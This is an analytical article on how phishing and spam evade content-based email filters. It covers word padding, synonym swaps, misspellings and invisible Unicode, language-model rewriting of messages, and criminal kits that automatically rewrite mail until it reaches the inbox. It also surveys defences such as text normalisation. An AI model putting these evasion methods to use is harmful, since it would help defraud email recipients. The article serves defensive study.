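# Content-Based Message Filters, Adversarial Rewording and the Value of Knowing the Sender

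## What can a filter see in a message, and what can the sender change?

A message filter is a program that determines which incoming emails, text messages or phone calls reach the recipient. Mail providers use filters against spam, which is unwanted bulk mail, and phishing, which tricks the reader into giving up a password, money or access to a computer. A filter can use two kinds of evidence, content and provenance metadata. Content is the words of the subject and body. Provenance metadata is data about where the message came from, such as the sending domain, the servers on its route, authentication results and the sender's past behaviour. A content classifier is a program that labels a message from its wording alone. Attackers try to evade it by rewording, which means changing the text so that the classifier mislabels the message but the message still has its intended effect on the reader.

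The main argument for relying on sender evidence is that an attacker chooses every word of the body but cannot fake the ten-year sending record of somebody else's domain. This argument isn't decisive, because attackers can also buy new domains and break into old accounts.

### The parts of one phishing email

In an invented example, an employee of a firm called Northfield receives a short email from "Northfield Payroll" with a link for confirming a bank account number. The firm's real domain is northfield.example, but the attacker has registered northfield-payroll.example. This is a lookalike domain, one that the attacker owns and whose name resembles that of a trusted organisation.

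| Part | In this message | Who writes it | What a change costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | "Bank details needed before Friday", then three sentences | Attacker | Almost nothing |
| Link | A page on the lookalike domain | Attacker | A few dollars for another domain |
| Display name | Northfield Payroll | Attacker | Nothing |
| Visible From address | payroll@northfield-payroll.example | Attacker | Nothing to type; a few dollars for a domain that passes authentication |
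| Reply-To | A free webmail address | Attacker | A new mailbox |
| Envelope sender | An address on the lookalike domain | Attacker's sending server | As for the From address |
| Server route | A rented server, then Northfield's own | Each server adds a line | Rent for another server |
| Authentication results | Pass, for the lookalike domain | Northfield's mail server | Control of a domain that passes |
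| Sender's history | Domain one week old, no earlier mail | Northfield's mail provider | Months of ordinary sending, or the theft of an established account |

An email has more than one sender address, and they need not match. Crocker (2009), in *Email Architecture*, a reference document on Internet mail, lists who sets each field. The author sets the From address, which the reader sees. The party that submits the message sets the envelope sender, where servers return undeliverable mail. Crocker calls that field's technical name, MailFrom, misleading because the address need not belong to the author or the submitter. The basic mail protocol doesn't verify the From address or the envelope sender. The author also sets Reply-To, which overrides the From address when the recipient replies, so an attacker can display one address and collect replies at another.

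The route is harder to fake from end to end. Every server that handles the message adds a line at the top of the header, the block of fields that precedes the text. Northfield's own servers wrote the topmost lines, so its filter can rely on them, but an attacker may have invented the lines below. The numerical address of the last machine to connect comes from the network layer, not the mail itself. Operators often treat it as authoritative, as Crocker notes, although it can be faked. Northfield's server then records the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the three main standards for checking whether a domain authorised a message.

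Domains are the cheapest piece of provenance to replace. *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, gives an average registration price of $4.71 for phishing domains and $8.62 for benign ones. *INFERMAL* (2025) modelled which features of a registrar attract phishers and found that free extras such as web hosting were associated with 88% more phishing activity. Its abstract links each dollar off the registration fee to a 49% rise in malicious domains. The researchers' own summary, Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, is more precise, linking a list price one dollar lower to 6.6% more malicious domains and a one-dollar discount to 49% more.

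Attackers buy domains in volume at these prices. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consultancy Interisle, counted nearly 85 million new registrations in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, of which 8.5 million were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* found that criminals had themselves registered 77% of the domains used for phishing. When a filter learns to distrust one lookalike domain, it costs the attacker about five dollars. But no registrar sells an aged account with a clean record, so the attacker has to build one slowly or steal it.

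### Three ways to classify the text

The oldest of the common methods gives each word a weight. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each word occurs in malicious and in legitimate training messages, then adds up logarithms:

score = log [P(malicious) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | malicious) / P(word | legitimate)]

If "verify" occurs in 8% of malicious messages and 1% of legitimate ones, it adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the score. A word that occurs in 1% of malicious messages and 4% of legitimate ones subtracts about 1.4. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class. It also ignores their order. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I give you money" and "you give me money", which have nearly the same word counts, although what matters in a fraud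 is who pays whom.

A transformer is a neural network that takes word order and context into account. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using the other tokens, so that "account" near "suspended" ends up with a different representation from "account" near "quarterly". Developers train the network on labelled messages until its output, a probability that the message is malicious, fits the labels. It can detect suspicious phrasing even when no single word is suspicious, but what it learns still depends on the training messages.

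The third option is to paste the message into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model for a label, without training it on labelled mail. Whoever writes the prompt decides which parts of the message the model sees. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested one prompt with only the subject and body and another that added the sender, links and attachment names. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) supplies the body, the sender's address and the links. The dataset in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) has fields for the sender's address and subject line, but in place of the body it lists a word count, a spelling-error count and an urgency score. All three count as phishing detection by language model, but only the shorter prompt in Toth et al. makes the model a content classifier in the sense used here.

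Some messages contain little for any of these methods to analyse. Park and colleagues examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that an industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, collected between June 2025 and June 2026. In 5.3% of them, the text had no recognisable story and was often just an instruction to visit a website. Nearly 139,000 carried a PDF, and these had much shorter bodies because the pretext was in the attachment. Phishing emails also routinely contain text that is invisible to the recipient, so a classifier that processes the raw message may analyse different words from those the recipient sees.

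### Thresholds and error counts

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter blocks. A lower threshold catches more malicious mail and blocks more legitimate mail. Recall is the share of malicious messages that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are malicious, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

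F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and F1 depend on the share of messages that are malicious as well as on the filter. The table below applies a hypothetical filter, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of about 1%, to two sets of messages. The first is a hypothetical inbox in which one message in a hundred is malicious. The second has the same class sizes as the test set in *JEV vs. LLMs*, which is 49% phishing.

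| | Inbox | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 100 | 740 |
| – caught | 90 | 666 |
| – missed | 10 | 74 |
| Legitimate messages | 9,900 | 760 |
| – wrongly blocked | 99 | 8 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 48% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Both columns describe the same filter. It seems to perform very well on the balanced set, but in the inbox more than half of the messages it blocks are legitimate. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a filter would perform in use. Recall and the false positive rate, taken together, are a better guide.

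Two models can also differ widely in how they trade missed phishing against false alarms, even when no one has set a threshold. In the test by Toth and colleagues, with only the subject and body to go on, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid and marked 29 valid emails as phishing, while Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 33 phishing emails and marked 398 valid ones as phishing.

Deployed filters often add up the scores of many small tests. The header of Klētnieks's (2021) mailing-list message, *Who should set the Sender*, shows one such total. The receiving server gave the message −1.9 points, all from a Bayesian word test, where 5 would have marked it as spam. The message also passed SPF and carried a valid DKIM signature, but the four sender-related entries cancelled out to zero. This is one message on one server, and large providers may weigh tests quite differently, but it shows that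 a filter can check the sender and still score a message almost entirely on its words.

### Spam, phishing and payment fraud

Filters catch some kinds of unwanted mail better than others, and a single score for "malicious email" can hide the difference. With the subject-and-body prompt, Toth and colleagues measured F1 scores on phishing of 0.893 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemini, but only 0.387 and 0.428 on spam. Qwen recognised just 25% of the spam and Gemini 29%, and they labelled most of the rest valid. These results are less damning than they sound, because spam is mail that the recipient did not want, and the wording of an advertisement does not reveal whether the recipient signed up for it. Toth and colleagues similarly note the thin boundary between spam and the promotional mail that modern inboxes file separately.

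Phishing has a clearer distinguishing feature, since the message must get the reader to do something harmful. In Park and colleagues' corpus, 73.0% of emails asked the reader to follow a link. Another 18.2% asked only for something else, such as calling a phone number, opening an attachment or replying. A filter that inspects links cannot catch these emails.

Payment fraud by impersonation, which the security industry calls business email compromise, mostly belongs to this group of messages without links. The attacker poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a transfer, or first asks whether the reader is at their desk. Among the emails that Park and colleagues classed as internal business, 60% asked for a reply and 18% for a click. They found only 6,499 of these emails, 0.2% of the corpus, though the count includes only those that people noticed and reported. Despite this small share,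 the FBI's complaint centre recorded about $3.05 billion in reported losses from business email compromise in 2025. A fraudulent request to pay an invoice may match a real manager's request word for word, and then only the sender's identity distinguishes the two.

### What the attacker wants, knows and pays

The attacker needs a message that scores below the threshold and still works on the reader. Many evasions that would count as successes in a laboratory fail the second condition. For example, a phishing email gains the attacker nothing if it passes the filter only because the request has been removed. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that attacks on fraud detectors should be limited by their cost to the attacker, rather than by how closely the altered input resembles the original, and that evasions also differ in how much they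 earn.

Studies of evasion usually fix in advance what the attacker knows:

- With no access, the attacker writes a message, sends it and learns nothing about the filter's verdict.
- With query access, the attacker can submit messages and see the label or score. A spammer gets a rough version of this by opening an account with the target's mail provider and checking which test messages land in the spam folder.
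- With full access, the attacker has everything. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

The terms "zero-knowledge" and "black-box" can be a little misleading, because both can cover attacks that query the filter. *Wild Patterns* classes attacks that rely on query feedback as "zero-knowledge", and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* (2020) defines a black-box attack as one that needs only the ability to query. A "black-box" result may therefore assume that the attacker can query the filter thousands of times for free. The 2020 survey treats attackers with a limited number of queries separately, since some cloud security services charge for each query. An attacker without fuller access can also train a substitute classifier on the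 filter's answers, find a message that defeats the substitute, and try it on the real filter. An attacker who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response is called an adaptive attacker.

Knowing which features to change helps an attacker only if the changes are practical. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier with this in mind. It rates the attacker's cost of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, with separate ratings for increases and decreases because adding something is often easier than removing it. A new domain counts as low cost and a new hosting server as medium. The training algorithm assumes that an attacker can shift each feature x within a range [x − l, x + h], which is narrower for features that cost more to change, and it picks decision rules that still work under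 the worst such shift.

Chen and colleagues tested this on spam links posted to Twitter, using 25 features of the links, their hosting and the posting accounts. The features did not include wording, which they note predicts spam well but is easy to change. Their best model raised the average cost of evasion 10.6-fold, measured as a weighted sum of feature changes against an attacker with full access. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 4.1%, which would be a serious problem in a real inbox. The researchers also based the cost categories on their own judgement rather than market prices, and the ranking would need to be redone for email, where an established account is probably the most expensive item.

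## How does rewording get a malicious message past a content classifier?

An attacker can reword a message in four main ways: padding it with innocent words, swapping suspicious words for synonyms, altering the characters inside words, or having a language model rewrite the whole text. The methods differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the filter and how much of the original message still reaches the reader.

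### One email, scored after each kind of change

Suppose Northfield's filter is a naive Bayes classifier that blocks any message scoring above zero. Every message starts at −0.4 because 40% of the training messages were malicious and 60% were legitimate. The fake payroll email contains three suspicious words, "urgent", "confirm" and "bank", with weights of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.1. For simplicity, its other words have zero weight.

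−0.4 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.1 = 4.3

A score of 4.3 means odds of about 74 to 1 that the email is malicious, so the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds words such as "minutes" and "Thursday" below the signature. Each has a weight of −0.3 because it is only about a third more common in legitimate mail than in malicious mail. Fourteen of these words lower the score to 0.1, and a fifteenth lowers it to −0.2. The filter now delivers the email with its request for a bank account number unchanged.

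The other methods can reach a similar score by different routes:

| Method | Change to the email | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.3 |
| Padding | Fifteen extra words at −0.3 each | −0.2 |
| Synonyms | Three replacements, weighing 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Altered characters | Three suspicious words turned into strings that have no weight in the filter | −0.4 |
| Full rewriting | A new text making the same request | Depends on every new word |

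Padding works because the classifier adds up the scores of the words in a message, so enough harmless words can offset the suspicious ones. A careful human reader would find an email that demands bank details just as suspicious if it also mentioned Thursday.

### Padding with innocent words

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set out the theory behind this kind of attack. They treated spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message costs the attacker something and every delivered message earns something. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes for which

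total fall in score ≥ current score − threshold

and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the Northfield example, if each added word costs one unit and delivery is worth 20, the attacker spends 15 and comes out ahead. If delivery is worth only 10, padding doesn't pay.

The attacker in this model knows everything, including the weight of every word. Dalvi and colleagues tested such an attacker against naive Bayes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before any attack, the classifier missed between 94 and 165 of the spam messages, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised false alarms. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, the classifier missed all 481. When the limit was instead 200 characters, it missed 477. The corpus probably made the attack easier than in an ordinary inbox, because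 linguistics vocabulary rarely appears in spam and the classifier therefore treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate.

A filter can also be designed to counter the attack. Dalvi and colleagues built a second classifier that estimates how likely it is that an innocent-looking message is spam after the best possible padding. It missed 93 to 164 of the padded messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attacker present. But this result assumes that the filter is built with knowledge of the attacker's costs and that the attacker doesn't know the filter has adapted. When the researchers had the two sides repeatedly take turns padding and retraining, they never reached a stable outcome. Words stopped counting as signs of innocent mail once they became common in spam, then counted again after the attacker switched to other words.

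Real spammers don't have a list of the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how far an attacker could get without one. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them jointly, so that the total separates the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

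| Attacker's access | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, using the best public word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Queries, using the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Queries, using the best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

An attacker without access to the filter has to guess which words it treats as innocent. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained them. The most common English words helped, but in most of the tests an attacker needed more than a thousand of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) counts both approaches as ineffective against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek had more success when they ranked words by how much more often they appeared in public samples of ordinary English, such as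 news articles, than in a public archive of spam. The top-ranked words are close to those the filter itself weights as most innocent, because naive Bayes calculates its weights in much the same way.

An attacker who can query the filter can test words instead of guessing which ones will work. Lowd and Meek's method finds a message so close to the threshold that a single word can change its classification, then uses that message to test candidate words one at a time. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, gives efficient methods for learning enough to construct an attack on any filter that adds up weights. Whether the queries are worth making depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

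Maximum entropy was the more accurate of the two filters, but also the easier one to attack with queries. At the same false positive rate, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It achieved this by giving some words very large weights, and adding its most innocent word alone moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an attacker.

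Lowd and Meek also gave these filters many features from the message headers, so the filters weren't pure content classifiers. Messages padded with innocent words still got through, because the filters added the scores for words and headers together, which let innocent words offset suspicious headers.

Padding preserves the original message, but the attacker has to explain or hide the irrelevant text. A filter might look for lists of unrelated words, though Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker can search the web for ordinary paragraphs containing many words the filter associates with legitimate messages. The only remedy they found effective was retraining the filter frequently.

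### Swapping words for synonyms

A synonym attack replaces suspicious words in a message rather than adding innocent ones to outweigh them. The attacker needs to know which words the classifier weights most heavily and which synonyms it weights less. Some heavily weighted words, such as "urgent", are easy to guess, but the weights of their replacements are harder to predict.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this attack on the same 481 spam messages, letting the attacker replace up to 20 words in each with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Naive Bayes then missed 408 to 414 messages, somewhat fewer than after padding, probably because any innocent word will do as padding, while most words have only a few synonyms, some of them just as suspicious as the original. Synonyms were harder to defend against, however. The classifier built to anticipate the attack still missed 164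 to 229 messages, compared with 93 to 164 after padding.

These counts assume that any WordNet synonym can replace the original word. In a real email, some synonyms wouldn't make sense. A thesaurus lists "report" and "story" as synonyms for "account", but an employee asked to confirm a "story number" would be too confused to fall for the message.

The same problem appears in research on other kinds of text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, studied classifiers for propaganda, rumours and false claims. They report that word-replacement attacks often change the meaning of a whole phrase, making the result unusable. In an earlier competition between such attacks, automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with human judgements of whether the text had kept its meaning.

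Word-by-word attacks can also require several thousand queries for a single text. Przybyła and colleagues think a platform would block anyone who tried this, and they generally capped their own attacker at 50 attempts. Their method uses a language model to rephrase a sentence, breaks the result into small replacements (such as "surge in" for "rise of"), and tries these in combination, keeping the most promising versions at each step. With few queries allowed, it did better than earlier word-swapping methods, especially on long news articles. It is less suited to email because it ranks versions by the classifier's probability score, which a spammer can't see from a test mailbox.

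Przybyła and colleagues broke up the rephrasings because, in their early tests, whole ones were usually not useful as attacks. They contained many changes where a single word might have been enough, and each extra change risks altering the claim. That risk matters more for misinformation than for phishing, because a false news story has to keep its claim, while a phisher only has to keep the request and can invent a new reason for it. Full rewriting therefore probably works better for phishers than for propagandists.

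### Altering characters inside words

A spammer can write "vi@gra", an example from Lowd and Meek, so that the filter misses a word the reader still recognises. The attacker needs only a rough idea of which words are suspicious. The message keeps its meaning as long as the reader can decipher the spelling, although misspelling "account" makes a message that claims to be from a bank somewhat less credible.

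Misspelling a word works on word-weight filters because they have no weight for a string that was absent from their training data. Lowd and Meek's filters ignored every token that occurred fewer than ten times in half a million messages, so a new misspelling would begin with a weight of zero. This advantage disappears once the filter has learned from enough examples. Legitimate senders don't write "vi@gra", so the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), by Wittel and Wu, groups letter substitution with layout tricks and random data as methods that had not yet had a strong effect on statistical filters.

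Attackers can now alter a message in ways the reader can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, includes letters from different alphabets that look identical and characters that take up no space on the screen. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that placed invisible characters inside financial words meant to lure recipients and sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday. These characters break up each word for a filter that processes the raw text, while the recipient still sees the word whole.

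Invisible characters preserve the wording perfectly, unlike synonyms or visible misspellings. But they work only if the filter doesn't strip them out before it scores the text, and their presence in the middle of an English word is itself a strong sign of evasion. The 2.37 million emails are those the attackers sent, not those that reached an inbox. Still, attackers presumably wouldn't run a campaign on that scale if every filter removed the characters.

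### Rewriting the whole text

A language model can change the vocabulary, tone and structure of a message in one step and still produce fluent text. The attacker needs to know very little about the filter beyond the common observation that threats, deadlines and large sums of money look suspicious. The Northfield email could become a polite notice about payroll records, with the same link and request but without the pressure on the reader.

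Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this method in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They tested three mail filters that organisations use (Gmail's spam filter, Proofpoint and SpamAssassin), three conventional classifiers trained on labelled emails, and five language models asked to label messages. They took 600 phishing emails from the older Nazario collection, which is mostly account and mailbox warnings, and 400 from older collections of Nigerian fraud letters, which typically promise the reader a fortune. They added an equal number of legitimate emails to each set.

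OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of each phishing email twice, once with only an instruction and once with the instruction and three sample rewrites to imitate. The sender's details stayed the same, so any fall in detection should come from the wording.

Two of the column labels in the printed results appear to be swapped. For Gmail, the count labelled as correctly identified phishing stays at 573 after rewriting, while the count labelled as correctly identified legitimate mail falls from 589 to 483. The researchers rewrote only the phishing, so the falling count must be the phishing that Gmail caught. On this reading, Gmail's recall fell from 98.2% to 80.5%, although the paper prints 83.0% for the second figure. The table below uses the corrected counts and shows the rewrites that followed samples.

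| Detector | Nazario, original | Nazario, rewritten | Fraud letters, original | Fraud letters, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 94.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 69.7% | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 70.2% | 97.5% | 79.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 81.8% |
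| GPT-4o | – | – | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | – | – | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 | – | – | 99.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | – | – | 96.5% | 77.8% |

Every detector did worse on the rewritten mail. Gmail missed 11 of the 600 Nazario emails before rewriting and 117 after. The three conventional classifiers generally lost the most, which fits their dependence on individual words, but Gemini 1.5, a language model, also lost almost 19 percentage points. Afane and colleagues report a second set of language-model results in which Gemini fell further, from 97.3% to 69.0%. They discuss these results with the Nazario emails, but the caption and totals match the fraud letters, so the two sets of results may differ in more than the emails used.

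Giving GPT-4o samples to follow made a large difference on the Nazario emails and almost none on the fraud letters. Gmail caught 93.2% of the Nazario emails rewritten from an instruction alone and 80.5% of those rewritten with samples. It caught 351 of the fraud letters rewritten without samples and 349 of those rewritten with them. Proofpoint caught slightly more of the fraud letters when they were rewritten with samples.

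In one of the paper's examples, the language model Llama 3 correctly labelled two mailbox warnings as phishing, and its explanations cited their urgency. It labelled the rewritten versions of both as legitimate, and its explanations cited the absence of urgency. One of these explanations also noted that the sender's address did not appear to be official and could be a warning sign, but the label was still "legitimate".

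Afane and colleagues argue that a calm, professional message also makes readers less defensive. This is plausible, but they measured detection, not how readers responded. Urgency is standard in phishing because it discourages people from stopping to check, so an attacker who drops it may get more emails delivered but fewer replies per email.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all five of the language models and the companies behind the commercial filters have had two years to adapt. Gmail also wrongly blocked 27 of the 600 legitimate Nazario emails (4.5%), far more than its users would tolerate, which suggests that the test conditions were unlike normal mail. The experiment is better evidence that rewording helps malicious emails evade filters than of how much it helps. In a further experiment, conventional classifiers recovered much of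 their lost performance after training on rewritten emails.

### What the newer measurements add

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster by Liu and Stirewalt from Washington State University, compared padding and rewriting as attacks on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using about 82,000 labelled emails. The attacker could change the text but had no access to the model's internals.

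| Attack on DistilBERT | Phishing detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Innocent words at the end | 99.0% |
| Innocent words at the start | 95.9% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 88.0% |

Padding did much less damage here than it did to the word-weight filters of 2004 and 2005, and rewriting did about three times as much damage as the more effective form of padding. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that takes context into account, since a few stray words don't change the meaning of the neighbouring sentences. The position of the padding made a difference to DistilBERT, though it would make none to naive Bayes. Liu and Stirewalt suggest that the model is especially sensitive to the beginning of a message. A simpler explanation may be that DistilBERT can process only about 500 tokens at a time, so words at the end of a long email may never reach it.

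These numbers are weak evidence. The poster doesn't give the number of emails attacked or report any check that the rewritten emails would still deceive anyone. In one place it also calls changes of position the strongest attack, although its results show that rewriting was stronger. The results support Afane and colleagues' finding that rewriting works against a classifier with near-perfect test scores, but they don't show whether it works against commercial filters.

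The remaining figures come from companies that sell email security. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026), a press release about a study of more than 20,000 malicious emails, reports that the AI-written share of observed phishing rose from 2.8% to 13.9% over the period. The company claims that these emails reached the inbox more than half the time, nearly double the rate for human-written ones. The release doesn't explain how the company recognised AI-written text, which is difficult to do reliably. The company also says that 72.6% of the successful AI-written attacks passed email authentication, and that the attackers worked from compromised accounts with established histories. If so, good wording may not be why those emails got through. Attackers organised enough to use stolen accounts may also be more likely to use language models.

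Mass rewriting also defeats the many defences that work by recognising a message, link or file that has already appeared elsewhere, because every recipient gets a different version. The laboratory tests don't measure this effect. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports data from the security company Cofense. In 2025, 76% of the links that began an infection appeared only once across Cofense's customers. Yet 94% of those links reused infrastructure that the company had observed before, because the attackers changed what was easy to change and kept the same servers.

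### Kits that test and rewrite automatically

The studies above mostly stop after one rewrite. A criminal can keep going until a version gets through, and software to automate this is now on sale. TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures, today's cybercrime tools* describes TheMailer, a phishing kit that researchers at the security company Varonis identified. Its sellers have advertised it on a criminal forum since March 2026, at $3,000 to $6,000 for a lifetime licence, and the advertisements have had more than 24,000 views. Buyers install the kit and use their own accounts to connect it to commercial language models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

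The kit's most relevant feature, Inbox Loop, sends a test message and checks where it lands. If it goes to the spam folder, a language model changes the text and the kit tries again. Another feature sorts targets by email provider, so that Gmail and Microsoft users can receive different versions. An option called "Remove AI patterns" is supposed to make the text look less machine-written.

There is much less evidence of what the kit achieves than of what it offers. TechRadar says Varonis examined a screenshot of a list of 145,133 email addresses, mostly at Japanese businesses and universities. The list suggests that someone had prepared a large campaign, but it doesn't show that the loop works. TechRadar reports no test in which a blocked message reached the inbox after rewriting, and doesn't say how many attempts this would take.

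Sellers of similar kits make even stronger claims. According to Varonis researchers quoted in KnowBe4's *New AI-Driven Phishing Platform Automates Attack Campaigns*, the sellers of a kit called SpamGPT promise "guaranteed inbox delivery" at the main email providers. Abnormal AI has described another kit, InboxPrime AI, which varies each message and whose sellers promise near-perfect delivery. Filter researchers would not believe such a guarantee, and the sellers have as much reason to exaggerate as any other software vendor.

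The phishing kit Bluekit delivers less than it advertises. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) says the kit advertises more than 40 website templates, automated domain registration and an AI assistant, among other features. Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform* reports that Varonis examined the assistant's output and found first drafts with usable structures that still needed editing before an attacker could send them.

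Inbox Loop is technically plausible, however. It is a version of the query attack that Lowd and Meek automated in 2005, with a language model in place of a word list. Its main weakness is poor feedback. An attacker who finds a message in the spam folder knows that the filter caught it, but not whether the cause was the words, the link or the sender. If the cause is a week-old domain, the kit could rewrite the text indefinitely without improving the result. The sellers seem to be aware of this, because TheMailer also offers account testing, delivery through proxies and automated exchanges of mail between the attacker's own sending accounts, none of which changes the wording of the message the victim receives.

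## Can a content classifier be made to resist rewording?

Filter designers have three main ways to make a content classifier harder to evade. They can normalise the text before scoring it, converting different spellings of a word into one standard form. They can train the classifier on reworded messages. Or they can build a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when an attacker adds words.

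| Repair | Works against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalisation | Misspelled words, invisible characters | Padding, synonyms, full rewriting |
| Training on reworded messages | Methods similar to those in the training data | Unfamiliar methods and language models |
| Monotonic classifier | Padding | Synonyms, altered characters, full rewriting |

### Normalising the text

Invisible characters are the easiest to deal with. A filter can delete them and replace letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble, so that it scores the words the recipient reads. Deleting invisible characters requires some care, because some of them have legitimate uses in Persian and Hindi.

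Visible misspellings are harder because the program has to guess which word the sender meant. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested a two-stage repair. The first stage is routine cleaning, which converts the text to lower case, removes numbers, special characters and very common words, and replaces web addresses with a placeholder. The second stage corrects spelling, changing at most two characters in a word, and separates words that have run together, so "settlment" becomes "settlement" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency".

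The researchers trained one set of classifiers on text from the first stage alone and another on text from both stages. The training data contained 24,000 phishing emails and 96,000 legitimate ones from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became public. They also tested the classifiers on 4,491 phishing emails and 22,458 legitimate ones from a later period to imitate deployment.

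Their best classifiers used Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of 100 numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. The representation of an email is the average over its n words:

v(email) = [v(word 1) + … + v(word n)] / n

The average leaves out any word that didn't occur in training, so an attacker who misspells "account" and "locked" in effect deletes them from the classifier's input. The remaining words determine the label.

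Kulal and colleagues attacked 498 phishing emails with DeepWordBug, a program that finds the most influential words in a text and inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters in them. They allowed up to 30 edits per email and tested five kinds of classifier. One of these, logistic regression, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It caught 443 of the emails (88.96%) before the attack and 12 (2.41%) after it. Kulal and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but every email in the test was phishing, so the percentages measure recall. After both stages of the repair, the classifier caught 406 of the 431 successful attacks. The version with routine cleaning alone caught only 67 of 423.

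If the 12 emails that resisted the attack would also be caught after repair, total recall comes to 84%, not far below the original 89%. The results for the other attacks on the same classifier are less uniform:

| Attack | Recall before | Recall under attack | Successful attacks | Caught after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 89.0% | 2.4% | 431 | 406 (94%) |
| The researchers' own attack | 89.0% | 13.9% | 374 | 350 (94%) |
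| TextBugger | 89.0% | 5.6% | 415 | 232 (56%) |
| Pruthi | 89.0% | 83.9% | 25 | 14 (56%) |

TextBugger is the important exception. It has no fixed limit on edits and only has to keep the meaning similar by an automatic measure. It altered 57% of the words, compared with 22% for DeepWordBug, and the spelling corrector could not reconstruct enough of them. A recipient would notice that much damage, but people still fall for many visibly crude scams.

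Some of the printed results contain errors. The paper gives 71.79% for the last row of the table, although 14 out of 25 is 56%. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, every figure under the Pruthi attack, including the average number of queries, is identical to the one under DeepWordBug. The paper's claim that they resisted the Pruthi attack best therefore probably rests on a copying mistake. The DeepWordBug counts for logistic regression add up correctly.

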